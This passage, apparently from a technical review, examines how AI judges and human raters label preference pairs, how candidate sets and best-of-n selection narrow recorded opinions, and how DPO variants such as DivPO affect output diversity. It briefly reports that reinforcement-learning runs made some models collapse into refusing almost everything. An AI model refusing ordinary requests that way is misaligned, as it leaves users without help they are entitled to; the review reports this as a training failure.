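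Other features of the set-up changed the verdicts far more than the choice of pool did. Swapping the order of the responses reversed between a quarter and almost half of the verdicts. When only the output format changed, from a structured object to a bare number, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs, with 146 verdicts moving from A to B and 3 from B to A. A lean of a few points towards the crowd is small by comparison, but if it is consistent across a whole dataset, it can matter more than a larger error that averages out.

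Nobody knows why the judges lean this way. Jha first suspected that the expert labels contain more random variation, so any competent judge would match them less often. If so, the gap should be wider for steadier judges. It narrowed from the least steady judge to the steadiest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. That may have been premature, since the pattern disappears when all pairs are counted, and three models are too few to settle the question. Jha's other suggestion, also untested, is that open-weight models learned crowd tastes from their own preference data, because developers typically buy those labels from crowd workers.

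An older comparison had the opposite result. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups label 209 pairs: highly educated staff with annotation training, and outside raters hired from the general public. The groups gave the same label on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. GPT-4 labelled 85 pairs, which a product team had picked mainly because the two groups differed on them. It matched the trained staff on 64% of these pairs and the outside raters on 44%.

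The 64% and 70% figures come from different samples, so comparing them is weak support for Yan and colleagues' conclusion that AI labels are less consistent with experts than human labels are. The second sample includes many pairs on which the outside raters had disagreed with the experts. On those pairs, GPT-4 was closer to the experts than the raters were. With 85 pairs, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, so it is suggestive at best.

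The two studies can both be right, because they used different prompts, experts and judge models. The prompts in the 2024 test included mathematics, logic and tables, where questions often have a correct answer that both an expert and a strong model can find. MultiPref consists of general chat, where people disagreed mostly about length and layout. The experts in the earlier study had also been through several rounds of one company's training and may have shared its idea of a good answer. The judge models were two years apart, but with so many other differences, the two results don't establish a trend from expert-like judges to crowd-like ones.

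### Why rankings can hold while labels reverse

Jha also ranked the six models that had written MultiPref's responses, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowd's, and got the same order both times. On MT-Bench, the labels from the benchmark's authors and from recruited experts also produced identical rankings, although the two groups had named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

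A ranking adds up all of a model's wins, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose models X and Y answer 1,000 prompts, and each writes the longer answer to half of them. One pool of raters always prefers the longer answer, and another always prefers the shorter. The two pools disagree on every prompt, but both score the match 500 to 500.

Now train a reward model on those labels. The standard loss, as Yan and colleagues write it out, has one term for each pair:

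$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\, \text{logistic}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Reversing a label swaps the two scores inside its term. Reversals can cancel here as well, but only between pairs whose texts differ in similar ways, regardless of which models wrote them. In the example, no reversals cancel. The first pool's labels produce a reward model that scores long answers higher, and the second pool's produce one that scores short answers higher. A model trained against either would learn to write answers of the length it rewards.

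Reversals unrelated to the text do much less harm. If 9.2% of labels flipped at random on a pair type where 60% of labels favour A, the share would fall to 58.2% and the best-fitting score gap would shrink from 0.41 to 0.33. So a developer can't predict from the reversal rate alone how much training will change. Jha measured only how the pools affect judge agreement, and calls the effect on reward-model training a conjecture.

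The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Switching rater pools changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and the closest two models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of trading places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated probability of a rank change is 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%. These projections assume that the shifts are independent between models and follow a bell curve, and six models are barely enough to check those assumptions. Still, a developer who sees the same leaderboard from two sets of raters learns very little about whether the individual labels agree.

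### Similar readings, different priorities

An AI judge might agree with one group because it interprets the responses as that group does, or because it favors the same qualities. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 AI judges choose winners for 50,013 pairs of responses, and also asked which response in a pair had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or specificity.

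One pair consists of two home-workout plans. Excluding two judges with severe position bias, eight judges preferred plan A and eleven preferred plan B. All 19 judged B more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently about insight judged A more insightful. They differed in which quality they gave more weight.

When two judges picked opposite winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure counts only the 22% of comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders. With a single reading of each pair, agreement falls to 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that most affect a verdict, such as factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%), than on harmfulness (91.5%). The 85.9% figure therefore overstates how much the judges agree about the attributes, especially those on which a judge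 can be factually wrong.

Seven people rated 21 hand-picked disputed pairs and, like the AI judges, agreed more often on attributes (92.8%) than on winners (57.6%). These rates measure agreement among people and among judges separately, so they don't establish that a person and a judge would read a given pair alike.

The best evidence on the gap between judges and people comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers kept each judge's attribute readings fixed and learned new weights for them from the labels in each of 17 datasets, nine of which had human labels. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the disagreement between a judge and a set of raters therefore comes from different priorities, which a few hundred labels can adjust. Most of the disagreement remained, and the new weights still describe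 one standard per dataset, so they don't help raters whose priorities differ from those of most raters in their dataset.

Judges also differ in their priorities. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put following instructions above correctness. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from different halves of the data and got nearly the same results. A developer who labels a whole dataset with one judge applies that judge's priorities to every pair, just as the judge that favoured compliance over refusal applied its preference to prompts that divided people.

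AI judges can underrepresent a minority taste, such as a preference for plainer formatting. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 evaluation of judge biases, includes a small test with 30 pairs that contrasted markdown (headings, bullet points and the like) with plainer text. Two people preferred the markdown side in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people. The plainer side won 43% of the human verdicts but would win only about 3% to 26% of the labels from those four judges. With so few verdicts, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the largest could not. Format was also a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so people do differ on it.

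### Demographic and political groups

People's preferences between chatbots vary with their age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talk to two anonymous models at once and pick a winner. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also called ties more often than younger people, 12.5% against 9.7%. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may come from what they asked about.

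If AI judges shared the tastes of one age group, their labels would favour the models that group prefers. But Petrova and colleagues used an AI judge only to analyse the conversations, and did not compare its preferences with anyone's. Most of the evidence on AI judges and social groups comes from a related task, in which people and models rate single texts.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the ratings with the spread of ratings from each demographic group, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. With no group named in the prompt, most models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Among instruction-trained models, the kind developers use as judges, the average score was 0.047 lower for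 Black raters than for White raters. That gap is equivalent to misplacing an extra 19% of the probability by one step on the scale. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

Each text had about six ratings in all, so a small group's distribution often comes from only one or two people, and such a rough estimate is harder to match. When the researchers equalized the number of raters, the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-trained models, but the gaps between them shrank.

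Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from partly the same data. They checked how often GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same label as each individual rater. The predicted chance of agreement stayed between 46% and 55% for every group, and disagreement among the raters mattered far more than which group a rater belonged to. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on a separate set of toxicity labels.

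The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions. Both used the same collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and both found the models somewhat closer to white raters. The conclusions differ on whether this is a general default, and the toxicity result from Brown and colleagues is good evidence that it is not, or at least that it depends on the task and on who signed up to rate. A difference of a few points is about as large as the crowd lean in Jha's study. Whether that is small depends on the use, because a researcher who labels 1,000 posts can tolerate an error that a developer might not want in every label used to train a model.

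The findings conflict most on education. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models what is legally reasonable. As a whole, the models' answers resembled those of older, white, male and more educated respondents, although strong leanings on any single question were rare. Elle (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Reward Model Perspectives*, where seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

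Elle posed survey questions to each reward model, scored every possible answer, and turned the scores into probabilities. The models varied widely in how well they matched people overall, but tended to favour the same groups. The rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67, and reached 0.91 for income. Two of the seven models came from projects that used AI-judged data, so AI labels are unlikely to be the only source of the shared pattern. Some of the result may come from a weakness in the method. When a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the probabilities come out nearly even, and any group whose own answers are widely spread will look well represented, whatever the model favours.

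A judge can also pass a test against raters as a whole but fail it for a particular group. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures whether agreement among the three falls. The judge passes if disagreement rises by clearly less than 10%. They ran the test on DICES-350, a set of conversations labelled for safety by raters whose backgrounds were known. Four of the judges passed when the labels came from all raters. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna failed among Latinx raters.

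A judge fails this test when the data do not show that it is close enough, which is more likely in a small group with few labels per item. The three failures are also not independent, because all three judges were compared with the same raters. Still, a good overall match can clearly hide a poor fit to one group. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups passed most of the time.

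The same test on MultiPref is one of the few that use actual preference pairs. Agreement among three human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one of them with Gemini-3.1-Pro raised it to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6-Terra instead lowered it to 0.24. A judge that raises agreement matches the raters' common view more often than a typical rater does. This makes it useful for producing majority labels, but a poor substitute for the person it replaced, who would have disagreed more often. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge also fails if it makes the labels too uniform.

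Some AI judges don't follow any group's opinions. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a small Gemma model rated the safety of generated images, and its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with those of a diverse set of people. The correlation was 0.23 when the prompt named a demographic group to imitate. It therefore makes sense to check whether a judge's ratings match any group's before asking which group's they match best.

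No published test appears to compare an AI judge's labels on pairs of chatbot responses with the labels of national, political or demographic groups on the same pairs. Suitable data are scarce. PRISM links feedback on chatbots to the backgrounds of 1,500 people, but Jha found when trying to use it that each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same responses. Its participants also skew young, white and educated, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024).

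A researcher could still have a judge label every participant's comparisons and calculate how often it agrees with each group. The comparisons could come from PRISM, the data from Petrova and colleagues, or Community Alignment, a dataset that grew out of a survey in five countries. Where the groups raised different topics, the judge might agree less with one group only because its members asked harder or more divisive questions. To rule this out, the researcher needs people from different groups to rate the same pairs, with enough raters in each group to distinguish a shared preference from one person's.

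## How candidate responses and best-of-n pairs limit the opinions recorded

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about giving grief time. If every candidate response is secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer. Replacing an AI judge with a perfectly representative group of people would not fix this, because they would be choosing from the same responses.

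The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that analysed MultiPref. The limit can be tight. If 40% of people would prefer a religious answer on every prompt, but only 15% of the candidate sets contain one, raters will pick a religious answer only 6% of the time on average (0.40 × 0.15).

Missing answers matter in training too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a step of DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response can never appear in the pairs. This is an idealization, since a real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, and training on some can shift the probability of others. But such a shift doesn't reflect whether people want the missing answer, because the pairs contain no information about that.

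### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared 21 language models with 15,000 people to find out how narrow the models' answers are. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four short responses to each.

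Three of the four responses expressed different values: one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced response. The researchers selected these three from options written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The fourth response was the model's default answer, written without any instruction about values.

Most sets used one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. A choice scored 0 if it was at the traditional or survival end, 1 if it was at the opposite end, and 0.5 if it was balanced. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on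 it.

Each of the 21 models generated 20 answers to each of the same prompts at temperature 1. A GPT-4o judge compared every answer with the balanced response that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models favored both secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers report that these answers matched only 41% of human preference scores, counting a score as matched if it was at least as high as the lowest model's on both dimensions.

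Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese showed the same tendency but varied slightly more. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

The 41% figure compares people's choices among hand-picked options with an AI judge's classifications of answers that models wrote freely. A person who picked the balanced response scored 0.5, but the judge almost always had to place a model's answer on one side of that response, so a mildly secular answer counted as fully secular. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the responses the researchers had labelled themselves, depending on language and dimension, but those were the short, hand-picked responses.

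The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the analysis ignores most of the choices Americans made. The researchers had a good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive and gave that side two of the four options. When they included the default choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression values but remained balanced between traditional and secular ones.

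Leaving out the default also makes the individual scores unreliable. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned the two main dimensions, roughly seven on each. If Americans chose the default equally often on all prompts, a typical American's score on each dimension is based on fewer than three choices. With so few, people with identical tastes would often get very different scores by chance. The survey is good evidence that people pick different responses to the same prompt, but weaker evidence that they fall into stable camps.

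### Widening the set

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also examined sets of four responses, the usual maximum when people compare answers. These sets bear more directly on preference data than a model's average position does. When they sampled the four responses separately from one model, 15% of sets included at least one traditional response and 30% included at least one survival response, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

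Drawing more samples per prompt might produce more sets that include a traditional response. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per response, and sets of 16 would include a traditional response 48% of the time. That estimate is probably too high. If traditional answers come up on only a few kinds of prompt, extra samples on the other prompts would not add any.

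The researchers instead had one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling. Unlike with separate samples, the model writes each response with the previous ones in its context, so a secular first response makes another secular one less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, even though the instruction mentioned neither. In the earlier example, where 40% of people want a religious answer, a random rater could pick one in 24% of the sets at 60% coverage, instead of 6%.

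Coverage does not show that people would want the added responses. The judge counted any response more traditional than the balanced one as traditional, and a model told to produce "diverse values" may write a stereotype of a religious answer that few religious people would choose. The mix of responses in such a set is also not an estimate of public opinion, since its purpose is to give raters something to disagree about.

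### Training on narrow and wide sets

A training experiment tested whether the narrow sets matter. It used opening prompts from conversations in the PRISM dataset, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. It used three versions of the candidates: separate samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and sets that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote with the diversity instruction.

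The researchers had a GPT-4o judge pick the response in each set that best expressed one assigned value, instead of using PRISM's human choices. They repeated this for all four values, trained two Llama models on the results, and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original version. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect on the value. The table gives the results for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model after DPO.

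| Value the judge looked for | Separate samples, one model | Original responses, 21 models | Diverse sets, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

One model with the diversity instruction did better than 21 models without it. Even secular-rational values, which ordinary samples already leaned toward, became easier to learn, because four similar answers give DPO little to contrast. The other methods tested were putting ten examples in the prompt, imitating the chosen responses, and reinforcement learning. Across all methods, values and model sizes, the diverse sets gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases.

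The paper's claim that all methods fail on ordinary samples is a little too strong, since DPO reached 67.6% for self-expression. The reinforcement learning results are also harder to compare across ordinary and diverse samples than the DPO runs in the table, which all used the same β. With reinforcement learning on ordinary samples, models tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger KL penalty, often several times the one they used with the diverse sets, but a stronger penalty itself keeps a model close to its starting point.

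In a test of 120 comparisons, the judge was 85.8% accurate on the traditional-secular dimension and 78.3% accurate on the other. Because it also evaluated the trained models, some of the gains could come from the models learning its quirks. The experiment still separates two causes of lost opinion well: the judge's labels and the range of candidate responses. An AI judge can favor traditional values when instructed to, but its labels have little effect if hardly any candidate response expresses those values.

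The team used its sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. The 3,603 participants came from the same five countries as the survey respondents, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people saw one default response and three responses written together under an instruction to be diverse. In later turns, all four responses were written under that instruction. The team told participants to follow their own opinions instead of guessing what the company wanted.

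At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate how preferences are distributed for each prompt. But the choice of prompts also limits which opinions are recorded. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the prepared prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, misinformation, hate speech and mental health, among other subjects. Participants could raise religion or politics in prompts they wrote themselves, but the prepared prompts were the ones meant to measure disagreement between people.

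*PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values, used only the participant-written prompts from Community Alignment for comparison, because the prepared ones might not reveal values clearly. Community Alignment's participants are also less representative than those in the YouGov survey. All had to know some English, and 69% of those in India were men. The dataset includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or political views.

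### Best-of-n, step by step

Community Alignment records a person's choice from a deliberately varied set of responses. Best-of-n pairs are usually built from ordinary samples, as in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), where gpt-oss-120b scored four responses to each prompt.

A single helpfulness score covered relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Suppose four responses score 9, 9, 7 and 4. A script picks one of the two 9s at random as the chosen response and the 4 as the rejected one. The other 9 and the 7 are left out of training. If several responses tie for the lowest score, the script can reject up to two of them, each in a separate pair. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer responses for their length.

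If the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 7, the prompt yields no pair, because the recipe requires a gap of at least two points. This rule can protect a minority view, because when the judge scores two opposing answers about equally, DPO doesn't directly train the model to favour either. Such near-equal scores may be common, since judges that score responses separately often produce ties. The minority view is at risk when the judge regularly scores it two points lower, because every pair that contrasts the two sides then favours the other one.

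The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also influenced the candidates before it scored them. It had written most of the answers the models learned to imitate in the previous training stage, supervised fine-tuning. The developers then kept only examples to which it gave full marks on all five criteria, including accuracy and level of detail. The four samples for each preference pair therefore came from a model already trained to produce the kind of answer the judge scored highly.

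### Separating the number of samples from the judge

How much of the loss comes from taking the best of n, and how much from using one judge? Suppose each candidate has an equal chance of being an answer of type A or type B. A judge that always prefers A picks a B only if all four candidates are B:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.9375$$

So A is the chosen response 93.75% of the time. Now let a different random person from a 60/40 population judge each set. The 60% who prefer A pick it whenever they can, and the 40% who prefer B end up with an A only if there is no B in the set:

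$$0.6(0.9375) + 0.4(0.0625) = 0.5875$$

| Candidates per prompt | Sets with both types | A chosen, one judge that prefers A | A chosen, random person each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 93.75% | 58.75% |
| 16 | 99.997% | 99.998% | 59.9997% |

Increasing the number of candidates from four to 16 raises A's share of chosen responses by about six percentage points with the single judge and by about one point with random people. Replacing the people with the judge raises it by 35 points with four candidates and by 40 points with 16. With random people, more candidates bring the chosen responses closer to the population's 60/40 split, because more raters see at least one response of the type they prefer.

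Under the single judge, the 6.25% of chosen responses that are of type B all come from sets with no A. The rejected response is therefore also a B, so the pair does not compare the two types and does not preserve the minority's view either. Whatever the value of n, the judge favours A in every pair that contains both types, and random people favour A in 60% of them.

Real judges score responses on more than one feature, which makes the number of samples matter more. Suppose a judge's scores for both types follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, but the judge adds half a point to every A. It would prefer an A to a B in 64% of one-to-one comparisons, a modest lean. If half the candidates were As and half were Bs, an A would be the top response 63% of the time at n = 4, 71% at n = 16 and about 80% at n = 200. Taking the best of many samples magnifies a small lean because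 the highest scores come disproportionately from the type with the bonus.

Human raters' leans partly cancel out. If 60% of the population had this lean towards A and 40% had an equally strong lean towards B, A would be the top response 53% of the time at n = 4, 56% at n = 200, and never more than 60% however large n was. A larger n makes each label reflect its rater's taste more closely, which is useful when raters differ but harmful when one judge labels everything.

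More candidates also raise the chance that an uncommon answer appears at all. If 5% of a model's responses express a minority view, at least one appears in 19% of sets of four and 56% of sets of 16. A person who holds that view could then choose it, but an AI judge biased against it would also have more opportunities to reject it.

Pan and colleagues derive a formula for how the chosen and rejected responses together shape a model trained with DPO:

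$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w(y) is the answer's share of the chosen responses and π_l(y) is its share of the rejected ones. An answer gains probability if it makes up more of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones, relative to other answers. The derivation assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, but they aren't when both come from the same four candidates. A developer could satisfy the assumption by pairing the best of n with a fresh random sample from the reference model. At β = 1, the trained model would then reproduce the mix of chosen responses exactly. In the example with n = 4, it would give A 93.75% of the time after training on the single judge's choices and 58.75% after training on random people's. A smaller β would raise both percentages, as it does in the KL-regularized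 optimum.

### Which response to reject

Developers usually look for pairs that produce the strongest model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one is not always best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of responses sampled per prompt from five to 200, using prompts from UltraFeedback and four models from the Llama and Mistral families. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses.

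Under the usual rule of pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one, more samples did not reliably improve performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance fell as the number of samples grew.

To find better pairs, Xiao, Ye and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their scores. They picked the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring responses and the ones nearest to five points in between: μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses can form 21 pairs. They built a separate dataset from each kind of pair and trained each of the four models separately on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

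The best results came from choosing a response at μ + 2σ or the maximum and rejecting one at μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than the usual rule. Pairs with close scores did badly, with a win rate of only 34.6% when the rejected response was at μ + σ. Pairing the maximum with the minimum produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting.

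They turned this into a simple method that takes the highest-scoring of all n responses as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. The lowest of five is usually poor but not extreme, so it stands in for μ − 2σ. With 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an adjusted win rate of 49.1% under this method and 42.0% under the usual rule. The gain looks smaller next to another team's earlier result of 48.2%, which used the usual rule and only five samples.

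Pan and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the quality of rejected responses often matters little. When they held the chosen responses fixed and varied the rejected ones, performance barely changed. The two studies still agree that a model learns little from a rejected response too similar to the chosen one. The largest losses in the 21-pair experiment came from such pairs. The difference between rejecting the minimum and rejecting μ − 2σ was only a few points.

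Neither result shows how these choices affect the range of opinions. Xiao, Ye and colleagues measured win rates and scores on academic benchmarks, but not output diversity. Their method changes how bad the rejected response is, but one reward model's scores still determine what counts as better. It also takes the best of up to 400 samples as the chosen response, so small biases in the reward model could grow considerably.

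### Choosing rare responses on purpose

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduced DivPO, which trains with the ordinary DPO formula but selects pairs differently to keep variety. After a reward model scores the samples, a setting called ρ defines two pools. Responses in the top ρ per cent of the score range can be chosen, and those in the bottom ρ per cent can be rejected. If the scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25, the first pool contains responses that score at least 8 and the second those that score at most 4.

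DivPO then pairs the most unusual response in the high-scoring pool with the most typical one in the low-scoring pool. At ρ = 0, this is the same as pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. At ρ = 50%, every response is in one of the pools. The researchers tried three measures of how unusual a response is: how low its probability is under the model, how rare its words are, and whether a language model picks it when asked for the most distinctive response.

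All the experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the model had to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than one in ten of them "Astrid". The researchers generated 10,000 people with each version of the model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of correctly formatted answers. The average ratio was 24.1% for the starting model and 8.5% after DPO with new samples generated during training. DivPO under the same conditions reached 54.1%, with 99.8% of answers correctly formatted. The "45.6% more diverse" in the abstract is the difference between 54.1% and 8.5% in percentage points. DivPO's ratio was about six times DPO's.

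This task suits the method unusually well because any correctly formatted description of a person is as good as any other. DivPO could therefore select for rarity alone, with some extra pairs to teach the format.

The second task involved a trade-off. The model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and ArmoRM scored the quality of the lists. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 5,000 training titles, then counted the distinct words across 16 responses to each test title. The results below are for the version that treats low-probability responses as unusual, and win rates are measured against the starting model.

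| Training | Different words in 16 responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the DPO model's 16 lists included "witness" and 10 included "global". The DivPO model with ρ at 30% used 58 different words, compared with 31 for the DPO model.

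The paper's headline result, a 74.6% increase in diversity, compares DivPO at ρ = 30% with DPO. The win rate dropped from 83.5% to 67.7%, though the abstract describes the two rates as similar. At ρ = 10% the win rate matched DPO's, but the gain was only three words. A difference that small may come from details of training, because at ρ = 1%, where the selection rule is almost the same as DPO's, the model used five fewer words. ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and decided the win rates, and people might have ranked the models differently.

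In the third task, the starting model wrote one-paragraph stories using the word lists that the trained models had produced. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. Sixteen stories contained 708 different words on average with lists from the DPO model and 814 with lists from DivPO at ρ = 30%, though the DivPO stories were of slightly lower quality.

Other methods that build diversity into DPO can reduce quality and completeness more. In a comparison on short stories, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that one of them, diversified DPO, increased diversity but averaged 0.534 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with a completeness rate of only 1.7%. Papers on newer methods, including *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), still use DivPO as a point of comparison.

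Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety in names and words, so their results do not show whether DivPO preserves opinions. Its selection rule suggests that it would do so only in some cases. If the reward model scores every answer of type A well above every answer of type B, the high-scoring pool contains only A whenever an A is available. DivPO would then teach the model more unusual ways of giving answer A. A rare B would have no chance of being chosen, though it would be less likely to become the rejected response, since the rule rejects typical responses.

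If the reward model scores both types equally, DivPO can overshoot instead. Suppose the model gives A 90% of the time and the rarity measure identifies B as unusual. The chosen response would then be a B in nearly every set that contains one. Training would push the model towards B whether 40% of people wanted that answer or only 4%, because DivPO's selection rule uses how rare an answer is among the model's own samples, not how many people support it.

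## Effects on the diversity of trained models' outputs

One-sided labels are a loss to users only if the models trained on them give a narrower range of answers. The direct way to check would be to train copies of one model on the same prompts and response pairs, changing only who labels the pairs, and compare how varied the copies' answers are. No published study appears to have done this.

### The missing experiment

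A good experiment would have eleven people and an AI judge label the same several thousand pairs of responses. Researchers would then train separate copies of one model on three sets of labels: one randomly chosen person's label per pair, the majority label of all eleven people, and the judge's label. Comparing the single-person copies with the judge-labelled copies would show the effect of replacing people with a judge. The majority-label copies would show how much of that effect a vote among people would also cause. Each set of labels needs several training runs, because even runs on identical labels produce somewhat different models.

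The measured difference in diversity also depends on the strength of training. In the earlier 60/40 example with β at 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time with individual human labels and 100% with a judge that always picks it. If researchers sampled 50 responses to a prompt, the model trained on human labels would have a 42% chance of never giving the minority's answer. At β = 0.5, the two models would be much easier to tell apart, giving the majority's answer 69.2% and 100% of the time. An experiment run only at low β could find no difference because both models had collapsed to the majority's answer.

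Consistent labels also imply a larger score gap, so a model trained on a judge's labels may move further from its starting point in the same number of training steps. Researchers would need to compare the copies at equal distance from the starting model as well as after equal training. Otherwise they could mistake faster learning for a loss of diversity in opinion.

Four studies have each used part of this design. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same tasks, and Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-judged datasets that cost the same. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the variety of outputs before and after training on human preferences. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, changed the political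 make-up of simulated raters.

| Study | What differed between the trained models | Main measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human or AI labels | Human evaluators' preferences | Output diversity |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Prompts, responses and labels | An AI judge's preferences | Shared response pairs, output diversity |
| Kirk and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by RLHF | Output diversity and quality | AI-labelled models |
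| Törnberg and colleagues | Party mix of simulated raters | How often two models' answers differ | Real raters, an AI judge, variety within a model |

Diverse Preference Optimization measured the variety of model outputs, but one reward model scored all its training responses, so the paper can't show how changing the labeller would affect that variety.

### Human and AI-judged data at equal cost

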